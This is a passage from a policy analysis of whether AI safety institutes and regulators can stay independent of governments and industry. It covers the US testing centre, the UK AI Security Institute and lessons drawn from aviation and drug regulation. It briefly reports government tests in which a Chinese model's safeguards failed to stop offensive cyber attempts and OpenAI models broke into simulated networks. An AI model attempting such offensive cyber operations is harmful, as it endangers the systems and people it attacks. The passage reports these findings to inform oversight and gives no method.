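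On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, she had recommended that it define urgency, record who requested and granted each exemption, and explain the exemption publicly. The Commission agreed to keep records and publish its justifications. In April 2026, it listed factors that could make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which would cover nearly anything. The civil society groups that had complained pointed out that the commissioner who grants exemptions is also responsible for simplification, and so may have to rule on exemptions for their own proposals. They added that "reality checks", one of the consultation methods the Commission offered for urgent proposals, usually involve only company representatives.

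The decision does not cover the AI omnibus, so it is not a finding that the Commission mishandled the AI Act. It does supply a sensible test, which is that a proposal is urgent if waiting for a proper consultation would defeat its purpose. The AI omnibus passes that test only in part. Companies would have faced the first high-risk duties in August 2026 without standards, so the legislature had to change the date before then. There was no comparable deadline for lightening the duties of smaller organisations, so those changes could have waited for the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. The Commission was consulting on that review until March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing (2026).

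AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* makes a similar point about the new bans. It accepts that the harms are severe, but objects that legislators inserted the bans into what they presented as technical simplification, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. The bans restrict what companies may sell, so it would be odd to call them a concession to industry. They show that officials and legislators can bypass a safeguard just as easily when the cause is good.

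EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights groups, argues that the changes weaken the Act and embolden industry lobbying, while Raposo thinks companies gained little except time. An impact assessment could have helped settle this by estimating how many people would go without protection until December 2027 and how much companies would save. Without one, the record supports viewing the postponement as a reasoned revision, but doesn't establish that its length was right. The record on the lighter duties is too thin to rule out that the Commission simply gave companies what they had asked for.

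### Did the Commission refuse anyone?

In early July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, but a spokesman ruled out any pause. The US government had already written to object to the code of practice. The Commission still published the code the following week, and the obligations for general-purpose models took effect on time in August.

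The Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk rules four and a half months after ruling one out. That reversal could suggest that companies got their way. The Commission's defenders can reply that the standards bodies had missed a second deadline in the meantime, which is a better reason for a pause than a letter from executives. But the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline by July, when the Commission was still insisting on the original dates. The Commission either expected the standards to arrive very soon or refused a delay that it could already see might be necessary.

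The Commission did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, which most directly affect the largest AI developers. Those companies have a great deal of money and access, so this is evidence against the idea that the Commission gives in whenever industry pressures it. The Commission's first decision about a company that signed the code and then ignored an expensive commitment will be better evidence of its independence than anything it said during the drafting.

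## Whether safety institutes can be independent of governments and of the companies they test

Unlike the European Commission, which can fine developers that break its rules, the American testing centre and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) can only report what they find. They lose much of their influence if someone else controls what they publish. Both belong to government departments, and a minister can tell them to keep a report private. Neither has a legal right to test a model, so a developer that dislikes their reports can stop cooperating. An institute that is independent of developers may still follow its minister's wishes.

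### Three names for the American centre

In late 2024, the American centre (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only secure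 deployment covers harm that American models might do to the public, and it covers only some of that harm.

NIST's current description of the centre also gives it the job of representing the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This job conflicts with the centre's testing work, even if no company ever lobbies it. If the centre reported that an American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could quote the report to defend the rules that the centre is supposed to argue against.

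According to the same description, the centre should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A government can reasonably prefer risks that testers can show to ones they can only imagine, but early warning is mostly about risks that nobody has demonstrated yet. An official who disliked a finding could also always call the risk unproven.

The centre's third name probably changed very little. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence", so the centre was not singled out. Some of its technical work has also continued through the political changes. In 2024 the institute set up a task force on national security risks with experts from the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Security Agency (NSA)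 and other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the group kept expanding after the 2025 renaming.

### Directors, deleted pages and paused reports

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

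On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, according to Transformer, the department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation.

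Trump signed his executive order on AI security on 2 June. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

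The order assigned the new classified tests of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. That probably leaves the NSA, an intelligence agency, with most of the expertise.

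Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. In a letter to Lutnick in August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors, and asked why (Khanna (2026)). But a Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks (*Scoop* (2026)). Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason for his departure. There is very little evidence that politics ended Fall's appointment, though there is good evidence that it ended Burns's. Still, the department had expected to name a successor within weeks, and more than three months later the centre had only an acting director, Raman.

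That was the position on 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press story about the centre's informal reporting to a White House office. The story's sources, two former officials, stayed anonymous to protect current staff from reprisals. Critics told the AP that the arrangement might politicize the centre's decisions, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. No altered finding has come to light. The informality is still troubling, because a formal order leaves a document that Congress can request, while outsiders may never learn of a phone call.

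The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and it neither denied nor justified the reporting arrangement. It said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

### What the centre stopped publishing

The AP's further claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. After the June pause, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July it and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October the centre joined other agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). On 24 November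 it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The centre therefore kept publishing its methods and some findings about Chinese models. It stopped reporting publicly on the American models that it tests under its agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and had published reports on only a small share of them even before the pause.

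A government's wish to protect American companies' reputations could explain this pattern, but so could a wish to avoid telling foreign hackers which American models are worth stealing. The security argument is reasonable, but it does not require complete silence, since a report can give the overall result and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, several weeks before the AP says Congress began asking questions. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings "to the extent possible", because they help companies and outside researchers.

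Khanna's complaint is harder for the administration to answer. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. According to Khanna, the centre had reportedly left such findings out of its latest evaluations. Keeping findings about Chinese propaganda secret does not protect American companies, and the omission is hard to call a change of priorities when the White House had announced none. The words "as appropriate" leave officials some discretion, but they have not publicly explained how they used it.

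Outsiders can learn something from a missing report if they know that the test took place. Suppose a centre tests 20 models in a year and four of the results are alarming. If the centre publishes a list of its tests and a minister blocks only the alarming reports, readers can see which four are missing and guess what they contain. Without the list, readers see 16 reassuring reports and no sign that any are missing. Blocking all 20 reports also hides the bad news, because even readers who know that four results were alarming can't tell which models they concern.

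That is why it matters that the deleted web page showed the public which companies had agreed to testing. A congressional committee could use a fuller list of completed tests to decide what to ask about in private. The list would not prove that anyone had suppressed a report, since there can be honest security reasons to withhold one.

### What developers give the American centre

The May 2026 agreements allow the centre to test models before release, assess them afterwards, and do research with the companies. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they build on earlier partnerships, which the department renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed those partnerships in August 2024. All these agreements are voluntary. Because the department's page is gone, outsiders cannot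 easily check whether a developer may veto a report, or how soon it can end the centre's access.

A developer that dislikes the centre may not need a veto, because officials can ignore the centre's findings. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall was briefed on what it could do, but that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision. The people who mattered were presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer found that the centre also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

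OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. The company may expect gentle treatment, or it may only want a tester that customers and foreign governments will trust. In September, Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them. The centre would be an obvious choice to do the monitoring, but it would need the companies' permission.

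The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the administration for designing its testing framework in secret, and warned of abuse and cronyism. It asked whether a developer that had made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had approved its model. If approval removed that liability, a company could benefit greatly from a secret test.

### How the British institute gets access to models

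The British institute also depends on companies' consent. The government signed public memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but neither is legally binding. The institute can still get access that ordinary customers don't have. For its latest cyber tests, it ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

In return, the institute finds faults in developers' models before criminals do. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which knows a lot about real attackers. Developers can also tell customers that a government has tested their models.

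Suppose testing is worth £4 million a year to the developer Larkfield, and a damaging public report would cost the company £30 million. If Larkfield puts the chance of such a report at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost is £3 million and it lets the institute in. If the institute becomes more outspoken and the chance rises to 20 per cent, the expected cost is £6 million and Larkfield is better off refusing. An institute that relies on Larkfield's goodwill therefore keeps its access only while that chance stays below about 13 per cent (4 ÷ 30).

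That limit rises if refusing harms the company. If hospitals will not buy an untested model and Larkfield would lose £5 million a year in sales by refusing, it should cooperate until the chance of a damaging report reaches 30 per cent (9 ÷ 30). A minister who publicly names companies that refuse could have the same effect. In this way, closeness to ministers can make an institute more independent of developers.

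Published evidence suggests that the British institute has used its access well. Transformer found that the public safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that the institute had discovered, and none that the American centre had. But the companies wrote those documents and could choose what to include. They may have left out American findings because these were classified.

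### Its money, staff and legal position

The institute gets most of its money from taxpayers, through its parent department. The AP's comparison with the American centre implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer puts the American centre's funding at $15 million, including part of a government loan, and the British institute's at almost six times that, or nearly $90 million. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff, so it has close to twice as much money per employee, which helps it compete with developers for engineers.

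Some company money reaches the institute's projects. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of a £15 million fund for alignment research that the institute launched in July 2025. This is a weak reason to doubt the institute's test results, because the grants support outside researchers and the sum is small compared with the institute's budget. The reason would be much stronger if these companies paid the testers' salaries.

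Staff are probably a more important link. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who has served as its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. In September 2025 the institute took its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Governments probably have few other places to find people who understand advanced models or state hackers. But former colleagues may share assumptions about which risks are serious, and experience in these jobs would not help the institute notice what happens to a patient whose appointment disappears.

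Ministers created AISI without an Act of Parliament and could close it in the same way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute simply as a research organisation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the government would legislate to put it at arm's length from ministers, but the government has not done so.

More general laws give some protection. The institute's officials are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code, which has a basis in statute, forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents, but its exemptions for national security and commercial interests would cover many test results. Neither law requires a minister to publish an inconvenient fact that an official has reported.

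Since early 2024, the institute's stated policy has been to publish selected results and withhold proprietary or sensitive information. It does not certify models as safe. The policy permits the institute to publish, and custom is the main reason to expect that it will continue to do so.

The institute's work narrowed when it was renamed in February 2025. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute continued most of its existing research, including work on whether people could lose control of AI systems. But it would now be much less likely to find out if Larkfield's model gave lower priority to patients with foreign names.

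### An alarming report about OpenAI's models

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) called this a rapid advance since April and said it supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities, the highest level on the company's own scale.

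The result was unwelcome because a government body had confirmed that a leading product could do something very dangerous if its safeguards failed. The same government has a partnership with the product's maker, and ministers who want businesses to adopt AI might have preferred that the finding stay private. The institute published it anyway, under its own name and with a full paper.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC then told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The institute had consulted the NCSC when designing its harder tests, so the NCSC already had reason to trust the result. The American centre had no comparable effect on the decision about Mythos and Fable.

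But the report is only limited evidence of independence, because the institute was agreeing with OpenAI, which had already rated the models "Critical", and there is no sign that a minister asked for silence. Publishing the same result about a model whose developer had called it safe, or after a minister had objected, would have taken more courage. The institute says it expects to test other companies' models, and one of those tests may provide a harder case.

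### Priorities and findings

The American centre's experience is a good argument for keeping institutes close to ministers. NIST is a scientific agency with a reputation for staying out of politics, and the centre's distance from power left it with little influence when the White House was deciding what to do about Mythos and Fable. Ministers listen to people at its British counterpart, and Leung also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Some people told the AP that moving American testers closer to Trump could similarly raise their prominence and perhaps their funding.

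There is also a democratic argument for letting governments set an institute's priorities. Testing every model for every danger is impossible, so someone has to choose what to test. If scientists at an institute chose to study discrimination instead of chemical weapons, voters who disagreed could not remove them as they can remove a government. On this view, the British decision to drop bias and the American focus on security risks are ordinary politics, whether or not they are wise.

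Closeness to government also makes an institute vulnerable when the government's attitude changes. The American administration showed new interest in testing in early May and paused public reports in June. British law would not prevent a future government from doing the same. Much of the British institute's influence today comes from ministers' trust, which a new prime minister might not share.

These arguments conflict less if ministers control what an institute studies but not what it reports. A useful check is whether the minister would have given the same instruction regardless of the test results. The British government narrowed the institute's work openly, for all developers, and before the institute had run the tests in question, so the instruction did not depend on their results. If a minister instead read the Larkfield report and then decided that hospital systems were no longer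 a priority, few people would believe the timing was a coincidence.

The American pause falls somewhere between these cases. It reportedly applied to all public reports on models and was supposed to last while agencies carried out the executive order, so it sounds like a general instruction. But the public learned of it from anonymous sources, and the centre released findings about Chinese models during the same period. If the government told the centre to stay silent only about American models, it was choosing which models' dangers the public could know about.

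The check can fail because a minister who expects a bad result can cancel the test. If an institute is told not to look for discrimination, it will have no findings about discrimination for a minister to suppress. Ministers should therefore announce their priorities and defend them in a legislature, as Kyle had to do before a parliamentary committee. Public debate cannot stop ministers from choosing badly, but it lets people see what is not being tested.

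### Free of industry and still without integrity

Many proposals to protect AI oversight focus on industry. For example, Birhane and colleagues want strict rules on contact with companies, and the Federation of American Scientists wants someone other than the developer to choose the developer's private evaluator. An institute could follow all of this advice and still serve the wrong purpose.

Suppose a country gives its institute a legal right to access every model, its own computers, and a generous budget from taxes. The institute hires nobody who has worked for a developer and meets companies only in public. Then the chief executive of Larkfield, a developer, criticises the government in a newspaper. The minister tells the institute to test only Larkfield's models for six months, leaving its competitors alone, and to publish the results just before an election. The results are all accurate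 and industry has no influence on the institute, but the government is using it against a political critic, much as it might use an agency under repressive law.

Burns's removal shows how a safety institute can become more independent of a company it tests but less independent of the government. Someone worried about capture might welcome the departure of a former Anthropic researcher who was in charge of testing Anthropic's models. But if the White House removed him because it disliked Anthropic, it made the centre more dependent on the president's opinion of a particular company. A general rule against hiring from developers would have applied equally to former OpenAI and Google staff.

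Politicization is easy to confuse with capture because it can also help industry. If a White House office stopped the centre from publishing a bad result about an American model, the company would benefit. This would be capture only if the company had sought the suppression and its pressure had helped bring it about. Officials might instead have acted on their own, to make American AI look strong against China. The two problems need different remedies, because banning contact with developers would not stop an order from the president's staff.

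Proving that someone has politicized the American centre is unusually hard. The usual test compares officials' conduct with a body's legal purpose. No statute defines the centre's role, though Congress has considered bills that would, so Lutnick could rewrite its mission in June 2025 without breaking any law. Critics have to judge officials against the centre's scientific purpose instead, which is to find out what models can do and report it accurately. Delaying publication damages that purpose less than a false report would, but an institute that seldom publishes gives other scientists little chance to correct its mistakes.

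An institute can lose its integrity even without pressure from ministers or companies. Its staff might exaggerate a danger to protect their budget, or avoid questions they cannot answer with their favourite method. Outside scientists are better placed than ministers or developers to notice this, if they can see the evidence.

### The five questions applied

The five questions can be put to both bodies, although some answers depend on conversations that nobody has made public.

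| Question | American centre | British institute | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a purpose it can hold against any party? | Doubtful. It tests American models and also promotes American AI abroad. | Partly. It has a clear focus on serious security risks, but ministers can change it. | How either body would act if its government gave it an improper instruction |
| Does it give reasons for departing from its rules? | Not for the deleted page or the continued silence on American models | It has a public policy on what it withholds. | Why either body withheld a particular result |
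| Are the participants balanced? | Fairly open on methods, closed on test results | Close to developers and security agencies, with little role for people whom AI might harm | What the White House office asks of the American staff |
| Can outsiders review its decisions? | Members of Congress can ask questions, but seldom see the evidence. | A parliamentary committee examines it, and it publishes some detailed papers. | Whether unpublished tests were accurate |
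| Has it ever refused its government or its industry? | No public example | It has published alarming results, but there is no public example of its defying a minister. | Whether staff have refused improper requests in private |

The American centre does better on participation than its recent history might suggest. It took public comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft advice about automated tests of language models (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a reply from civil rights groups, praised the attempt to make tests more reliable and argued that such standards matter because they determine what testers measure. In May, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on handling AI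 incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes better sharing of incident information in its list of future work.

These groups can influence how the centre tests models, but they cannot see its results for American ones. A civil rights group might persuade the centre to add a test for discrimination and never learn whether any model had failed it. Selznick would have recognised the risk that participants get a visible role while the important decisions happen elsewhere. Anyone will be able to check partly whether that has happened here by comparing the final guidance with the comments.

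The British institute has the opposite problem. It publishes more about the models, but developers and security agencies are much closer to its work than hospitals or patients are. This may do little harm when the institute tests hacking ability, because developers and security agencies know how attacks work. It matters more when the institute decides which dangers to study.

The evidence on whether either body would refuse a government or a company is poor. Burns had only four days in the job, and Fall has not publicly given a reason for leaving. If Fall resigned over an improper request, that would be the strongest evidence of integrity in the centre's history, but the resignation would not be evidence of integrity if the appointment was always temporary. The British institute has had fewer occasions to refuse anyone, because its government wanted its results and developers mostly agreed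 to the tests.

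## Which safeguards protect an open regulator

No statute protects the American testing centre or the British institute, so both rely on custom and on whoever is in office. Legislators could reduce that reliance by creating legal duties. Regulators of medicines, banks, electricity and aircraft have worked under such duties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### A fixed purpose and a protected director

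A purpose written into statute mainly guards against politicization, because a minister who wants to change it has to ask the legislature. It can also reduce capture if it means that regulators don't have to promote the industry they police. The United States has separated these two jobs several times. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil companies and inspected their rigs, and the Obama administration broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety duties.

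The FAA still came to trust Boeing too much, so a purpose free of conflicting aims does not guarantee protection against capture. A narrow purpose also slows a regulator down. If a statute limited an AI centre to studying cyberattacks and chemical weapons, the centre would need a new law before it could study anything else.

A director is harder to politicize if they have a fixed term and ministers can dismiss them only for a stated cause. The best-known evidence comes from central banks, whose legal independence Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored in up to 72 countries. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence had no visible link to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs more often. That fits Krygier's view that legal protections work only where other institutions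 make people respect them. These findings are correlations, and a country that dislikes inflation may also be more likely to set up an independent bank.

There is also some evidence about the quality of appointees. David Lewis (2007) used the grades that the George W. Bush administration gave its own federal programmes, and found that those under political appointees scored lower than those under career officials.

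In *Seila Law* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the head of an agency from dismissal by the president if that person led the agency alone and the agency had significant executive power. The ruling would probably apply to a regulator that can block AI models. A centre that only tests models and reports on them may have a better claim to protection, so the body with less power could be more independent.

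### Who pays, and on what terms

If an agency depends on an annual budget, the government can weaken it by cutting its funding. Fees from industry remove that threat, but they can make the agency easier to capture.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepts deadlines, which it renegotiates with industry every five years. The fees sped up approvals. The Government Accountability Office reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But Carpenter and three co-authors (2012) found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times, so the deadlines may have reduced safety somewhat.

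Fees are more dangerous when a company can take its money to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it regulated, and a bank could change regulators by changing its charter. A Senate investigation found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied up to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later. Regulators with safer funding also missed the dangers of that period, so fees can't fully explain the office's failure. For AI, a compulsory levy on every large developer would at least prevent a company from moving to a more lenient regulator and taking its fees with it.

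Payment matters just as much for private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on an experiment that changed this for a randomly selected group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings retaken. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

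The experiment supports proposals such as a clearinghouse that assigns evaluators to AI developers. But it tested the changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat readings. Checking whether an auditor has judged a model's behaviour correctly is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney a second time.

### Meeting records and the revolving door

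Publishing records of meetings costs little and helps outsiders detect both capture and politicization. Since 1993, an executive order has required the White House office that reviews regulations to disclose its meetings with outsiders. Haeder and Yackee needed those records to compare lobbying with changes to rules.

Publishing records of meetings can make officials less candid. In 1993 the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the same transcripts and found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared, and they judged the overall effect to be positive. An AI agency could avoid much of the problem by publishing who attended a meeting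 and what they asked for, but not what its own staff said to one another. Such a record would still miss unlogged phone calls.

Limits on moving between regulator and industry are also meant to prevent capture, but the evidence that such moves cause capture is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. By contrast, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those interested in private jobs generally enforced the law more aggressively, although those based in Washington showed signs of leniency.

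The two results are compatible if officials try to show future employers whatever those employers value. A company that wants patents gains directly from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants someone who knows how to fight a hard case. AI developers could want either. Larkfield might hire a government tester because she finds faults its own engineers miss, or because she has been lenient with it.

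### Paying for the public's side

Ayres and Braithwaite worried most about public-interest groups that have a seat but no staff. Funding these groups addresses that weakness and protects against capture. The main difficulty is choosing who receives the money.

From 1975 the Federal Trade Commission could spend up to $1 million a year to cover the costs of groups that took part in its rulemaking. Critics complained that the commission favoured groups that agreed with its staff, and Congress restricted the programme in 1980. An AI agency that chose which patients' groups to fund would face the same suspicion, and groups hoping for next year's grant might hesitate to criticise the agency.

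In Florida, the legislature rather than the regulator appoints a Public Counsel to represent utility customers before the commission that sets electricity and telephone prices. Stephen Littlechild (2009), formerly Britain's electricity regulator, found that settlements between the Public Counsel's office and the utilities produced most of the price reductions that customers won between 1976 and 2002. The office had a great advantage over anyone who might represent hospitals against Larkfield, because its clients all wanted lower bills, while hospitals, patients and hospital staff might want quite different things from a rule on AI agents.

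### Reasons, courts and expiry dates

Courts can enforce a regulator's duty to give reasons, which means little without enforcement. In 1981, under President Reagan, the American traffic safety agency dropped a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags if it doubted the belts. The justices did not order the government to require airbags, but the Transportation Department issued a new rule the following year, and airbags eventually became standard.

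Courts have been a fairly strong check on hurried policy changes since then. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked legal challenges to the first Trump administration's agency actions and, by its count, the government lost or backed down in more than three-quarters of them. Earlier administrations lost about 30 per cent. These figures do not measure whether the courts were right, but ministers cannot count on a court to accept a poor explanation.

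Judicial review can slow an agency down. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst describe how the traffic safety agency, after several defeats in court, shifted from writing standards to ordering recalls, which judges seldom overturned. A recall fixes one defect in cars already on the road, whereas a standard can make every new car safer. But Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied federal rulemaking as a whole and found little evidence that procedural requirements had seriously slowed it or reduced the number of rules. How much review slows an agency probably depends on how often its opponents sue.

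Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether an agency or a power is still worth having. They could guard against capture and outdated rules, but they also let a determined minority end an agency or a power by blocking its renewal. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to keep terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals from industrial plants. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, the programme's authority expired, and inspectors lost their power over about 3,200 high-risk sites.

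The fees the FDA collects from industry also expire every five years. Because the agency would lose a large share of its reviewers without them, industry negotiates each renewal from a strong position. It therefore seems wiser to put expiry dates on technical AI rules, such as lists of tests, than on the body that writes them.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA once chose these employees, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, the Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

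The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

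The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 described several facts that never reached the officials who needed them. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee who represented the FAA agreed with this approach.

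The most serious loss came in 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. The training officials had agreed that MCAS could be left out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

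A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

Much of this was deception, which does not prove capture because an honest official can be deceived. An international review by aviation regulators (2019) put more weight on organisation, finding that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS over so many documents that the FAA could not assess the system as a whole. But the House committee also described two other disputes, over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. Legislators had also encouraged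 delegation. Less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that made it easier for manufacturers to keep delegated work.

Congress changed direction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work and give that person an adviser to contact directly. Manufacturers may not interfere with the people they select. They must also disclose systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design. The act also gave legal protection to manufacturers' employees who report dangers.

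The Act kept delegation and tried to repair the flow of information. This seems to have helped somewhat. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible. It also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what employees experienced. That January, a fuselage panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault that the reform of design approval would not have caught.

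### Four proposals before Congress

As of early December 2026, four proposals in Congress would give the United States a statutory AI oversight body, and none is law. One would write the existing testing centre into law. The other three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three.

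Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support. Three House members released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. In the table, a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues leave open in their comparison.

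| | Testing centre bill | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
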